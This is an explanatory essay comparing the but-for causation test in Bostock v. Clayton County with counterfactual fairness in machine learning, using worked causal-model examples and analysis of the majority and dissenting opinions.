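# The but-for test in Bostock v. Clayton County and counterfactual fairness in machine learning

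## The two tests and the terms they use

Courts applying US employment law and researchers studying fair machine learning both ask whether a decision about a person would have been the same if that person's sex had been different. The answer depends on what else changes along with sex, which the question does not specify. Suppose a woman with seven years of experience is rejected for a job that requires eight. If only her sex changes, the decision stays the same, because a man with seven years of experience would not get the job either. But suppose she lost two years of work to childcare that a man in her position would not have done. If her work history changes along with her sex, she has nine years of experience and the employer hires her.

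The leading legal case is *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone merely for being gay or transgender breaks the law against sex discrimination, because changing the employee's sex would have changed the employer's choice. In machine learning, *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. The tests differ because counterfactual fairness lets experience, grades and anything else that sex affects change along with it, while the Court compared an employee with a colleague of the other sex who was otherwise the same in the employer's eyes.

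Every claim about what would have happened depends on which facts are kept fixed. Machine-learning researchers use two accounts of such claims, and Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, describe a recipe common to both: decide which facts to keep fixed, then vary the supposition, then trace its influence. The order matters because someone who changes sex first and decides afterwards what to keep fixed can often get whichever answer they like.

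### Title VII and its two kinds of discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination at work. It applies to employment agencies, labor unions and employers with fifteen or more employees, according to the statutory text in *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency Congress created to administer the law. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* recounts that Congress was responding mainly to the Black civil rights movement and added sex to the list of covered traits in a last-minute amendment.

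The central provision, section 703(a)(1), forbids an employer to turn away an applicant, fire a worker or discriminate in pay and other conditions of the job "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". These five traits are protected attributes, meaning traits on which the law forbids basing certain decisions. Congress added four other parts of section 703 only in 1991, according to the notes to *§ 2000e–2*, the section's number in the U.S. Code. Section 703(k) governs disparate impact, and section 703(m) governs decisions with mixed motives. Section 703(l) bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of a protected attribute. Section 703(n) limits later challenges to practices that carry out a court judgment or consent order in a discrimination case.

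Lawyers sort Title VII claims into disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment, the kind of claim at issue in *Bostock*, means intentionally treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means a neutral practice that burdens one group more and lacks sufficient justification. The worker need not prove intent in a disparate impact case. Under section 703(k), the worker shows that a particular practice causes the disparity, and the employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. A worker can also win by identifying an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt.

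The distinction matters for the job that requires eight years of experience. If the employer applies the requirement evenly and did not adopt it to keep women out, the woman with seven years has no claim of disparate treatment. If the requirement turns away many more women than men, she may have a claim of disparate impact, and the employer may answer that the job needs eight years. The statute does not allow this defense, called business necessity, against a claim of intentional discrimination.

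### But-for causes and motivating factors

The words "because of" in Title VII require a standard of causation, and the statute now has two. The traditional standard is but-for causation. A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would not have happened, and one outcome can have several. If an employer rejects women without a degree but accepts men without one, then sex and the missing degree are both but-for causes when a woman without a degree is rejected, since changing either would have got her hired. The employer cannot avoid liability just by citing the missing degree.

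Section 703(m) requires the worker to show only that the protected attribute was a "motivating factor" in the decision, even if other factors also motivated it. Suppose a manager did not want a woman in the post, and the applicant also lacked a license that the manager demands of everyone. She would have been rejected even if she were a man, so her sex was not a but-for cause, but it was still a motivating factor. However, if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision regardless, the court may declare the violation, issue some kinds of injunction and award legal fees, but it may not award damages or order the employer to hire her. The Court in *Bostock* noted this more forgiving standard but did not rely on it, because but-for causation was enough to decide the case.

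### Comparators

A worker who alleges disparate treatment often points to a comparator, a real or imagined person of another group whose treatment serves as the benchmark. A guide by the Stanford AI Lab borrows an example from the EEOC's manuals, in which a company's rule is to fire any employee charged with stealing company property, and it fires a Black employee under that rule. If the company only suspended white employees who faced the same charge, it treated him worse than people in the same situation, and an investigator may infer a discriminatory motive from that difference unless the company can explain it.

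The white employees are good comparators here because they worked for the same company and faced the same charge. But no general definition says when two people are "similarly situated". Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, argue that choosing a comparator involves a normative judgment about which differences between people count. They distinguish a comparator who matches the complainant in everything except the protected attribute, such as the man with seven years of experience, from one whose other characteristics have been adjusted for the effects of that attribute, such as the man with nine.

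### A causal graph of a hiring decision

To say exactly how the adjustment works, Kusner and colleagues use the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A small invented example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A company uses software that gives each applicant a score, and the software takes two inputs, sex and years of experience. That makes three variables:

Sex → Experience → Score, with a further arrow Sex → Score

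This is a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to the variables they directly affect. Sex has an arrow to experience because childcare interrupts women's careers more often than men's. It also has an arrow directly to the score because the software learned from biased past decisions to deduct points from women.

A graph shows which variables affect which, but not by how much. For that each variable that has causes needs a structural equation, a formula that gives its value in terms of those causes. Let Woman equal 1 for a woman and 0 for a man:

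Experience = 8 − 2 × Woman + U

Score = 10 × Experience − 5 × Woman

The background variable U stands for everything outside the graph that makes one person's experience differ from another's, such as health, luck and the local job market. Nobody observes it directly. In this example, U averages zero among women and among men. A structural causal model consists of a graph, its equations and its background variables.

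Suppose Maria has seven years of experience. The average woman in the model has six, so Maria's U is +1, and her score is 70 − 5 = 65. To find out what would have happened had she been a man, we use an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it, and leaves all the other equations in place. Setting Woman to 0 while her U stays at +1 raises Maria's experience to 8 + 1 = 9 years and her score to 90. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, treat a person at a given moment as a particular setting of the background variables, and in this sense the man with nine years of experience is still Maria.

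Experience and score both changed because they are descendants of sex, meaning that sex affects them directly or through other variables. U did not change because it is not a descendant of sex.

An intervention on Maria's sex compares two versions of one person, so comparing her with a male applicant who also has seven years can't replace working through the equations. The average man in the model has eight years, so that applicant's U is −1. He has done a little worse than one would expect of a man, while Maria has done a little better than one would expect of a woman. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with the simpler equation X = A + U, in which two people who differ in A but have the same X must differ in U.

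The example also shows that "the effect of sex" can mean two things. The direct effect is the change in the score when sex changes and experience stays the same. For Maria, that is 5 points, from 65 to 70. The total effect is the change in the score when sex changes and everything it affects changes with it, which is 25 points, from 65 to 90. The other 20 points come from the change in experience.

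### The tests side by side

In the attribute-flip test, an auditor changes only the protected attribute in a system's input and checks whether the output changes. Maria's score goes from 65 to 70, so the software fails the test. The auditor needs access to the software but doesn't need a theory of how sex affects careers.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a prediction for a person keep the same distribution when the protected attribute changes in the causal model and its descendants change with it. Maria's score goes from 65 to 90, and the software fails this test too. (The definition refers to a distribution because in most realistic models the data do not pin down a person's U exactly, so the model yields a range of predictions.)

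Under *Bostock*, an employee's sex is a but-for cause if the employer would have made a different choice had the employee's sex been different. The test applies to an actual decision, so the result depends on the employer's cutoff. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 68, Maria loses the job because of the deduction, and her sex is a but-for cause when she is compared with a man of equal experience. If the cutoff is 80, that man is rejected too, so her sex is not a but-for cause on that comparison, although she might still argue that it was a motivating factor.

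If the company removes only the 5-point deduction, Maria scores 70, and she still scores 70 after an auditor flips her sex in the input. The software therefore passes the attribute-flip test, but it fails counterfactual fairness because as a man she would have had nine years of experience and a score of 90.

### A common misdescription

Many accounts of counterfactual fairness describe the attribute-flip test or a matched pair instead. *Fairness*, a lesson in Google's online machine learning course, presents it as the requirement that two examples "identical in all respects" except a sensitive attribute receive the same prediction. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a counterfactual world in which only the protected attribute has changed, "everything else remaining equal", but then gives the formula of Kusner and colleagues, which defines a different requirement. An engineer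 who relied on either description would compare Maria with a man who has seven years of experience, find that the corrected software gives both 70, and wrongly report that the software is counterfactually fair.

Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what does not causally depend on the protected attribute. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) criticizes the criterion but correctly states that it holds constant everything not causally downstream of the attribute. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) also points out that changing the sensitive attribute alone does not produce a counterfactual sample.

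The loose description does no harm where the protected attribute has no effect on the other inputs, because then there is nothing downstream to adjust. How much harm it does elsewhere depends on how strong those effects are. Alvarez and Ruggieri tried both kinds of comparator on records of 21,790 law school applicants, using an admissions rule of their own that looked only at undergraduate grades and an entrance test. For each non-white applicant they compared the rejection rate among 100 similar non-white applicants with the rate among the 100 white applicants closest to the comparator, and they counted a significant gap as a case of discrimination. Matched comparators produced 64 cases. Comparators adjusted for the effects of race on grades and test scores produced 400. (The rule never looked at race, so an exact match would always have received the same decision. The 64 cases arise because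 the nearest neighbors are only approximate matches.)

For sex, the same procedure gave 258 cases with matched comparators and 296 with adjusted ones, a much smaller difference. That fits the causal model Kusner and colleagues fitted to data from the same survey. The link from sex to grades and test scores was very weak, so changing an applicant's sex in the model barely changed anything else.

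## But-for cause in Bostock

The Court decided *Bostock* together with two other cases. In all three, an employer had fired a longtime worker shortly after the worker revealed that he or she was gay or transgender. Gerald Bostock had been a child welfare advocate for Clayton County, Georgia, for a decade when he joined a gay softball league, and the county soon fired him for conduct "unbecoming" an employee. Donald Zarda, a skydiving instructor in New York, lost his job days after mentioning that he was gay. Aimee Stephens presented as a man when a Michigan funeral home hired her. In her sixth year there, she wrote that she would live and work as a woman after an upcoming vacation, and the funeral home fired her before she left. One federal appeals court threw out Bostock's suit, while two others let Zarda's and Stephens's go ahead. Zarda and Stephens both died before the U.S. Supreme Court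 ruled for the workers, six votes to three, and their estates continued their cases. For the appeal, the employers did not dispute why they had fired the workers (665), so the justices only had to decide whether firing someone for being gay or transgender is firing "because of" sex.

### The majority's argument

Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote the majority opinion. His argument runs as follows, with page numbers from volume 590 of the *United States Reports*, where the case begins at page 644:

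1. An employer violates Title VII if it intentionally treats an individual worse because of that individual's sex, in firing or in another action the statute covers (657–658).
2. The employer acts "because of" sex if it would have chosen differently had the individual's sex been different, even if other factors also contributed (656, 659–660).
3. An employer that fires a man for being attracted to men would have kept a woman who was attracted to men (660).
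4. An employer that applies such a rule intends to penalize men for something it accepts in women (661–662, 667).
5. So an employer that fires a man for being attracted to men violates Title VII.

The Court's argument depends mainly on the words "because of" and does not require a broad definition of sex. The employees believed that even in 1964 "sex" covered some norms about gender identity and sexual orientation, but they accepted the employers' narrower definition for the sake of argument. The Court therefore assumed that "sex" meant only the biological distinction between male and female (655).

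The but-for test, Gorsuch writes, directs a court "to change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (656). His first example is a collision that happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn. If either driver had avoided their mistake, there would have been no crash, so each mistake is a but-for cause, and the first driver can't avoid liability by blaming the second. Congress has written "solely" or "primarily because of" into other statutes when it wanted a stricter standard, but it did not do so in Title VII (656–657).

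The opinion then applies this to an employer who fires any woman he discovers to be a Yankees fan (661). His rule sorts his staff like this:

| | Yankees fan | Not a Yankees fan |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | Fired | Kept |
| Man | Kept | Kept |

The woman in the top left cell would have kept her job if either her sex or her allegiance had been different, so both are but-for causes of her firing. The employer cannot defend himself by saying that he only dislikes the Yankees, since he tolerates men who support them. If he fired those men too, her sex would make no difference and Title VII would not apply. Nor does it apply when an employer fires a woman for lateness that he would not have tolerated in a man (660).

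Gorsuch's central example has the same structure. An employer has two employees, a man and a woman who are both attracted to men, and "to the employer's mind" they differ in no relevant way except sex (660). The employer fires the man for being attracted to men and keeps the woman. The employer has penalized the man for a trait it accepts in the woman, so his sex is a but-for cause of the firing. Gorsuch treats transgender status the same way: an employer who fires a woman identified as male at birth, but keeps an otherwise identical employee identified as female at birth, has relied on the sex identified at birth.

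The two employees have to match only "to the employer's mind", meaning that they differ in nothing the employer cares about except sex. They need not have led similar lives, and nobody has to work out what sort of career the man would have had as a woman. The employers replied that the two also differ in sexual orientation, because the man is gay and the woman is straight. Whether the comparison should hold sexual orientation constant became the main dispute about how to apply the test.

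The majority also rejects the defense that an employer treats the sexes equally if he fires lesbians as readily as gay men. It relies on the text of section 703(a)(1), which refers to an "individual" three times and never to men or women as groups (658). Suppose an employer fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine. Women and men may fare about equally as groups, but each of these employees would have kept the job if they had been of the other sex and behaved the same way. The employer has therefore broken the law twice (659). A data scientist who compared only the rates at which this employer fires men and women could miss both violations.

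### The holiday party and the question of intent

The majority also needs to show that the employer meant to discriminate by sex. Gorsuch imagines an employer whose policy is to fire anyone known to be homosexual (661–662). At the office holiday party, a model employee introduces a manager to Susan, the employee's wife. Whether the policy requires firing the employee depends entirely on whether the employee is a man or a woman, which Gorsuch has not yet said. An employer who carries out the policy as designed must therefore take sex into account, even if his ultimate goal is to exclude gay people. Gorsuch compares this to burning down a neighbor's house to improve the view, which is still intentional despite the further purpose (661).

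Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, draws the opposite conclusion from the party example (692–693). Suppose the employee is a woman. The employer presumably knew her sex before the party and still rated her a model employee. At the party he learned her sexual orientation, and he fired her because of it. In Alito's view, her sex had nothing to do with the employer's motive.

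Alito is persuasive about what prompted the firing, but that doesn't show that her sex was not a but-for cause. The employer had known all along that she was a woman, but a fact can make a difference to the outcome even if the person acting already knew it. The driver in the collision, for example, may have known all along that the light was red. Alito's stronger point is about intent, because he takes a disparate treatment case to require that the employee's sex "motivated the firing" (691). The majority requires only that the employer deliberately apply a rule that penalizes one sex for what it permits in the other, whatever he calls the rule and whatever he hopes to achieve by it (667). The disagreement is therefore about which part of this employer's agreed state of mind counts legally as intent.

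### Phillips, Manhart and Oncale

The U.S. Supreme Court relied on three of its own precedents to show that this reading was not new (663–665). In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), a company refused to hire women with young children but hired men with children of the same age. The company argued unsuccessfully that its rule depended on being a parent as well as on sex, and that the company tended to favor women in hiring overall. The case has the same structure as the Yankees rule, with young children in place of the baseball team. It shows that adding a second criterion does not make a policy lawful if the policy penalizes that criterion in only one sex.

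*Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) concerned a pension plan that required women to contribute more than men because women on average live longer and so draw more benefits. Everyone accepted that the employer had no ill will toward women and that its statistics seemed accurate. The plan aimed at equality between the sexes as groups, but an individual woman might pay more and still die as early as a man. The Court applied a "simple test", which asks whether the employer would have treated an individual woman the same regardless of her sex (664). It would not have, because a man in her job paid less.

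*Manhart* is the most relevant case for anyone who builds predictive systems. The employer used sex to predict how long a worker would live. The prediction was accurate for the group, but that was no defense for applying it to an individual. The simple test also requires very little information about the woman herself, because a court can look up what the plan charged a man without estimating how long she would have lived had she been one.

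In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), a man alleged that his male co-workers had singled him out for sexual harassment. The justices unanimously let his claim proceed because he alleged that the men would not have treated him this way had he been a woman. They conceded that men harassing men was not Congress's main concern in 1964, but held that a statute's words govern even when they reach beyond the problem that prompted it (664).

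In *Bostock*, Gorsuch draws three conclusions from these three cases. First, it doesn't matter what an employer calls its practice, since the employer in *Manhart* could say its practice was based on life expectancy and the one in *Phillips* could say its was based on motherhood. Second, sex need not be the main cause. Third, treating men and women fairly as groups does not excuse treating an individual man or woman unfairly (664–665).

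The precedents firmly establish that sex can be one cause among several and that treating men and women equally as groups is no defense. They are less helpful in answering Alito's objection about intent. The employers in *Phillips* and *Manhart* wrote sex into their rules, one by turning away mothers and the other by charging women more, so they clearly meant to treat the sexes differently. A rule against employing gay people does not mention men or women. To bring it under the precedents, Gorsuch has to restate it as two rules, one against men who are attracted to men and the other against women who are attracted to women (667). The restatement is accurate, but Alito disputes this step.

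### What else a worker must show

But-for causation is only one element of discrimination under Title VII. The Court says that the statute "does not concern itself with everything that happens" because of sex (657). The employer must have taken an action the statute covers, such as refusing to hire, firing or changing the terms of a job. The action must have treated the individual worse than others similarly situated. In a disparate treatment case, the employer must also have intended the difference in treatment (657–658).

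These requirements exclude much that a but-for test alone would include. If an office has separate bathrooms for men and women, an employee's sex is a but-for cause of which one the employer assigns. But the employer has not necessarily discriminated, because "discriminate against" refers to differences in treatment that injure the person (681), and the but-for test does not determine whether separate bathrooms injure employees.

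The requirements of intent and similar situation also exclude the long causal chains that counterfactual fairness is designed to detect, such as the effect of Maria's sex on her years of experience. *Bostock* does not make these chains disparate treatment. Gorsuch writes that firing gay workers is sex discrimination because the employer must intentionally treat individuals differently by sex to carry out such a policy, not because the policy has "some disparate impact on one sex or another" (661).

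If changing an applicant's sex in a test changes the result, that is evidence about but-for cause, which is one element of a Title VII violation. An auditor who called every such result a violation would leave out most of the legal definition.

### The ordinary-meaning objection

Both dissents object that ordinary readers have never understood "because of sex" in the way the majority does. Alito argues that a statute's words mean what they conveyed to reasonable people when Congress enacted it. He imagines a group of average Americans in 1964 who read the bill to tell their representatives whether they approve of it, and asks whether they would have thought it protected gay or transgender workers (706). Had someone surveyed every living American that year, he writes, it would have been hard to find any who thought so (685). He adds that people were already familiar with such language and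 understood it to promise equal treatment for men and women. California's constitution of 1879, for example, provided that nobody could be barred from a lawful business or profession "on account of sex" (706–707).

Justice Brett Kavanaugh concedes more in a separate dissent, assuming for the sake of argument that firing someone for being gay does, "as a very literal matter", draw a distinction based on sex (783). But he argues that courts follow ordinary meaning, and a ban on vehicles in a park does not ordinarily cover a baby stroller (785). A phrase can also mean something narrower than its words taken separately, as with "cold war", which does not mean any war fought in winter (787). To show how people use the phrase at issue, he describes an employer who must dismiss two of four workers, a straight man, a straight woman, a gay man and a lesbian (790). An employer hostile to women dismisses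 the two women, while one hostile to gay people dismisses the gay man and the lesbian. Most people would say these are different prejudices with different victims. He says Congress has drawn the same distinction, since every federal statute that prohibits discrimination by sexual orientation names it separately from sex (791).

Kavanaugh's version of the objection concerns whether Congress, in banning discrimination because of sex, outlawed every decision that would have been different had the employee been of the other sex. This objection would still apply even if everyone agreed about what would have happened to a female Gerald Bostock.

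The majority replies that the objection confuses a legal test with the way people explain events in conversation (666–667). If a friend had asked Bostock and Zarda why they lost their jobs, they would probably have said it was because they were gay. But in conversation people name the cause that will most interest the listener, and reciting every but-for cause "would be tiring at best". The woman in *Phillips* might well have told her friends that the company rejected her for having young children, yet she still won her case.

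That answers the argument about what a fired worker would say, but it does not fully answer Kavanaugh, who is asking what a phrase means rather than which cause a speaker would mention first. The majority accepts that a phrase can ordinarily mean something different from its separate words, but says that neither the employers nor the dissents offer another account of what these words mean (675). This is a little unfair to Kavanaugh, who offers evidence that people treat the two kinds of discrimination as separate categories, though he gives no definition that would classify unfamiliar cases.

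The history of Title VII makes that a serious gap, because people's first impressions of what counts as sex discrimination have been a poor guide. In its early years the EEOC considered it helpful, not discriminatory, for newspapers to list men's and women's jobs separately. Some courts held that an employer could fire a woman for refusing his sexual advances, and the appeals court in *Phillips* itself saw no sex discrimination in turning away mothers (679). Alito regards such cases as plain sex discrimination, but many judges of the time did not. An employer could still reply that the public eventually came to understand Title VII as covering those cases, whereas courts had refused for decades to extend it to sexual orientation. By Kavanaugh's count, roughly thirty federal judges ruled on that question in the first ten appeals courts to consider it, and all of them said that Title VII did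 not apply.

### How far the ruling reaches

The U.S. Supreme Court decided only that an employer may not fire someone simply for being gay or transgender. It declined to address bathrooms, locker rooms, dress codes, or other federal and state laws that forbid sex discrimination (681). It also left open how Title VII applies to employers with religious objections, who may have defenses under other laws (681–682).

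Back and Cole (2021), in *Potential Application of Bostock v. Clayton County to Other Civil Rights Statutes*, a report for Congress, pointed out that federal law also forbids sex discrimination in housing, credit and education. They expected *Bostock*'s reasoning to apply most readily to statutes that are worded like section 703(a)(1) and also use but-for causation, and less clearly to the rest. Courts tested the reasoning mainly in education cases. Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 forbids discrimination "on the basis of sex" in education programs that receive federal money, and by 2021 two appeals courts had applied *Bostock* to it in disputes over school bathrooms.

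The question reached the Supreme Court in a case about school sports. A 2021 West Virginia law limits girls' teams to students who are biologically female. B. P. J., a transgender girl who had taken puberty blockers and hormones, wanted to join her school's girls' cross-country and track teams. According to the Congressional Research Service's *West Virginia v. B.P.J* (2026), the appeals court that ruled for her relied on one of its earlier decisions extending *Bostock* to Title IX. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *West Virginia v. B. P. J* (2026), decided on June 30 together with a case from Idaho. Kavanaugh, who had dissented in *Bostock*, wrote for six justices, including Gorsuch.

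The opinion deals with *Bostock* in a few sentences on pages 13 and 14, stating that Title VII and *Bostock* "are not relevant in this very different statutory and factual ...". Title VII generally requires employers to treat men and women without regard to their sex, whereas the rules under Title IX expressly allow separate teams. If a school may have a girls' team, the only question is whether it may limit that team to biological females. The Court in *Bostock* had said it was not addressing "anything else of the kind". The three justices who dissented on the constitutional claim agreed that the Title IX claim failed and that *Bostock* did not require otherwise.

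Those pages contain no challenge to *Bostock* within employment law. The majority restates its holding without criticism, and Gorsuch wrote separately to argue that his earlier opinion "supports, not undermines" the result. He reads both decisions as assuming that sex means biological sex and that it need be only one cause. He says they differ on the meaning of discrimination. In *Bostock* everyone agreed that firing a person because of sex counts as discrimination, so only causation was in dispute. In the sports case, he argues, a team for biological girls does sort students by sex, but Title IX anticipates single-sex teams and does not treat them as discrimination (concurrence, 2–4). The Court did not decide whether a state may choose to let transgender girls play on girls' teams (3).

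## The comparison person: what stays the same when sex changes

For Gerald Bostock, the but-for test asks whether Clayton County would have fired him had he been a woman. The employers replied that changing only his sex also changes his sexual orientation, because a man attracted to men becomes a woman attracted to men. To isolate the effect of sex, they argued, a court must hold orientation constant by also changing the sex he is attracted to (671). The right comparison is then with a woman attracted to women. The county would have fired her too, so on this view Bostock's sex made no difference.

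The two sides agree that the county would have kept the straight woman and fired the lesbian. They disagree only about which woman Bostock should be compared with.

### Alito's four employees

Alito objects that the majority "loads the dice" when it treats a man and a woman who are both attracted to men as differing only in sex (696). An employer who does not want gay workers would see a gay man and a straight woman. Apart from the five protected attributes, Title VII lets employers decide which differences between workers matter, even foolishly, so an employer who thinks that Scorpios make bad employees may refuse to hire them. In Alito's view, the two employees therefore differ in both sex and orientation, and someone who knows only that the man was fired can't tell which difference was the reason.

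Alito accepts that this could end in a "battle of labels" (697), with one side calling the man's offending trait "attraction to men" and the other calling it "homosexuality". To break the tie he adds two more employees, which gives four (698):

- a man attracted to men, whom the employer fires
- a woman attracted to men, whom the employer keeps
- a woman attracted to women, whom the employer fires
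- a man attracted to women, whom the employer keeps

The two fired employees differ in their own sex and in the sex they are attracted to. But both are attracted to their own sex, and Alito infers that this is the employer's real motive.

This is a good guess about what the employer has in mind, because one short description fits all four outcomes. But a short description can combine two facts, and "attracted to their own sex" compares an employee's sex with the sex that the employee is attracted to. The dispute is over whether a court should treat the result of that comparison as a separate trait and hold it constant while changing the employee's sex, and the four outcomes don't settle it.

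### One rule, two codings

The dispute is easier to follow as a question about data. Suppose an employer records two facts about each employee, the employee's sex and the sex the employee is attracted to, and dismisses anyone for whom the two match. (Bisexual employees come later.) A second employer records sex and sexual orientation, and dismisses everyone recorded as gay. The two employers dismiss exactly the same people, and anyone could work out either set of records from the other. But the attribute-flip test gives opposite results for the two sets of records:

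| Employee | Decision | Flip sex, keep the sex they are attracted to | Flip sex, keep orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man attracted to men | Dismissed | Woman attracted to men: kept | Woman attracted to women: dismissed |
| Woman attracted to men | Kept | Man attracted to men: dismissed | Man attracted to women: kept |
| Woman attracted to women | Dismissed | Man attracted to women: kept | Man attracted to men: dismissed |
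| Man attracted to women | Kept | Woman attracted to women: dismissed | Woman attracted to men: kept |

Flipping sex reverses all four decisions with the first employer's records and none with the second employer's. Gorsuch's comparators are in the third column and the employers' are in the fourth.

The reason is simple to state in symbols. Let *s* be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, let *t* be 1 for someone attracted to men and 0 for someone attracted to women, and let *g* be 1 for someone who is gay and 0 for someone who is straight. Then *g* = 1 exactly when *s* = *t*, so any two of these facts determine the third. The employer dismisses an employee when *g* = 1. Changing *s* while *t* stays put turns every match into a mismatch and every mismatch into a match, so the decision always changes. Changing *s* while *g* stays put never changes it. Gorsuch's instruction to change one thing at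 a time can't be followed literally here, because changing any one of the three facts forces a change in another. (Neither column considers whether Bostock would have been attracted to men at all had he been born female, which is the sort of question that counterfactual fairness raises.)

Suppose the workforce has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 40 of each are gay. The employer dismisses the 80 gay employees. Because this is 4 percent of each sex, the policy satisfies demographic parity, meaning equal rates of favorable decisions across groups. With the first coding, flipping everyone's sex would reverse all 2,000 outcomes: the 80 dismissed employees would keep their jobs and the other 1,920 would lose theirs. Only the 80 could sue, since no one else was harmed. With the second coding, no outcome would change. The test's result therefore depends on both the rule and its coding. If an auditor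 reports that hiring software passed an attribute-flip test but doesn't report which other facts the software recorded, the report omits something that may have determined the result.

The first coding can protect fewer employees than the second. An employer who dismisses everyone attracted to men might dismiss 40 men and 960 women, nearly every woman in the company. Under the first coding, which protects Bostock, the sex that people are attracted to stays constant. Sex is then not a but-for cause of any of these dismissals, since men and women attracted to men are all dismissed. Under the second, orientation stays constant, and sex is a but-for cause of all of them, since a straight woman would become a straight man and keep her job. Even under the first coding, the women could bring a disparate impact claim, or argue that the employer chose the rule to get rid of them.

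There are sixteen possible policies for dismissing or keeping the four kinds of employee. Four of them pass the flip test under the first coding and four pass under the second. Only two, dismissing everyone and dismissing nobody, pass under both.

### The open window and the 1950s workplace

The U.S. Supreme Court gave three replies to the employers' objection. The first is that the objection could succeed only if Title VII protected men and women as groups, or if sex had to be the sole or main cause of a firing (671). This reply is the weakest of the three because an employer can accept that the statute protects individuals and that one cause among several is enough, and still maintain that sex is not a cause when orientation is held constant.

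In his second reply, Gorsuch addresses the employers' question of how sex could be necessary to a firing if a person of the other sex might also be fired under the same policy. He compares the firing to opening a window (672). On a cool day your house is too warm, so you open the window. The cool air outside and the heat inside are both but-for causes of your opening it, even though you would also have opened it had it been warm outside and cold inside. Similarly, being male and attracted to men can combine to get one person fired, while being female and attracted to women can combine to get another fired.

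The window example has the same structure as the table, and it answers the employers' question. It is less helpful in choosing between the codings, because one could recode the window too. Someone might say that you opened it because the outside air would make the room more comfortable, and that if we hold this constant, the outside temperature makes no difference. But holding it constant would be perverse, since it only summarizes the two temperatures, which can change independently. Gorsuch's example is therefore persuasive if orientation is also just a summary of two other facts about a person. An employer could reply that orientation is a trait in its own right, which people recognize in themselves and others respond to.

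The third reply is the strongest because it works whatever kind of trait sexual orientation is. Gorsuch imagines an employer who wants to revive the gender roles of the 1950s by hiring only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries (672–673). The employer turns down a qualified woman who applies to be a mechanic. He would have hired a man with her qualifications, so her sex is a but-for cause. But he can object just as the employers in *Bostock* did. He can say that comparing her with a male mechanic changes both her sex and her failure to conform to 1950s gender roles, and that the right comparator is a man who also fails to conform, by applying to be a secretary. The employer would have turned that man down too, so by this reasoning there was no sex discrimination, which Gorsuch writes that nobody believes.

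Alito's method would also clear this employer. Suppose a man and a woman apply for each of the two jobs. The two rejected applicants differ in sex and in the job they sought, but they have in common their departure from the roles of the 1950s. By Alito's reasoning, nonconformity is then the employer's real motive. Anyone who defends the employers' comparator has to explain why a court should hold orientation constant but not conformity to gender roles.

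Alito does not address the mechanics example directly, but elsewhere he accepts that a stereotype can be evidence of sex discrimination when the employer would tolerate or value the same trait in the other sex. He argues that the expectation of heterosexuality is different because it applies equally to men and women (699–700). The 1950s employer could say the same about his expectation that everyone keep to the work of their sex. His rule requires different things of men and women, but so does a rule that everyone be attracted to the other sex.

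Interracial marriages raise the same problem. Lower courts have held that firing someone for being in an interracial relationship is race discrimination. Suppose the employee is Black and has a white wife. If a court changes his race and keeps his wife the same, he is a white man with a white wife and keeps his job. If the court instead keeps the marriage interracial, he is a white man with a Black wife, and the employer still fires him. The employers in *Bostock* wanted the equivalent of this second comparison, which would make the lower courts' decisions wrong.

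Alito does not want that result. He concedes that, leaving history aside, it is "not easy to see" how those decisions fit the terms of Title VII (701). He defends them by arguing that hostility to interracial relationships was integral to keeping Black people subordinate, whereas hostility to gay people is not historically tied to a project of subjugating men or women (702). The second claim is open to dispute, but even if both are true, Alito relies on history rather than the words "because of" to choose the comparator in each case.

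### Features that constrain one another

Computer scientists face the same difficulty when some combinations of features in their data are impossible. Cooper and Bousdira (2026) study this problem in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, where classifiers are systems that assign people to categories. In one of their examples, the law allows only women to take a three-month parental leave. An auditor cannot compare a woman who took that leave with an otherwise identical man, because no man can have the same record.

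Their starkest example has three yes-or-no features, *a*, *b* and *c*. Only *a* is protected, and it is true if and only if exactly one of *b* and *c* is true. The classifier outputs *a*, so its decision depends entirely on the protected feature. It still passes a flip test limited to possible people, because no two possible people share *b* and *c* but differ in *a*.

Cooper and Bousdira leave the letters abstract and do not discuss *Bostock*, but "male", "attracted to men" and "straight" satisfy their constraint. With those meanings, the classifier accepts every man and rejects every woman, and still passes. So if a court had to change a person's sex while holding constant both their orientation and the sex they are attracted to, it would never find a comparator, and even an employer who hired only men would escape liability. The employers are right that Gorsuch changed two things, but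 their own comparator also changes two things.

Constraints can also hide the influence of sex in less artificial rules. In another of the paper's examples, a company lets employees work from home if they have recently taken parental leave, except part-time employees who took leave both before and after the birth. Sex is not one of the rule's conditions, so the rule passes the flip test. But at this company, women who give birth must take both kinds of leave, while part-time men may not take both. Among people who took leave, the exception therefore applies to all part-time women and nobody else.

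To catch such cases, Cooper and Bousdira look for explanations of each decision. An explanation is a minimal set of a person's features that guarantees the decision for every possible person who shares them. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same people and more. A decision is fair if at least one remaining explanation contains no protected feature. The classifier that accepts only men fails this test because the only remaining explanation for accepting a man is that he is male.

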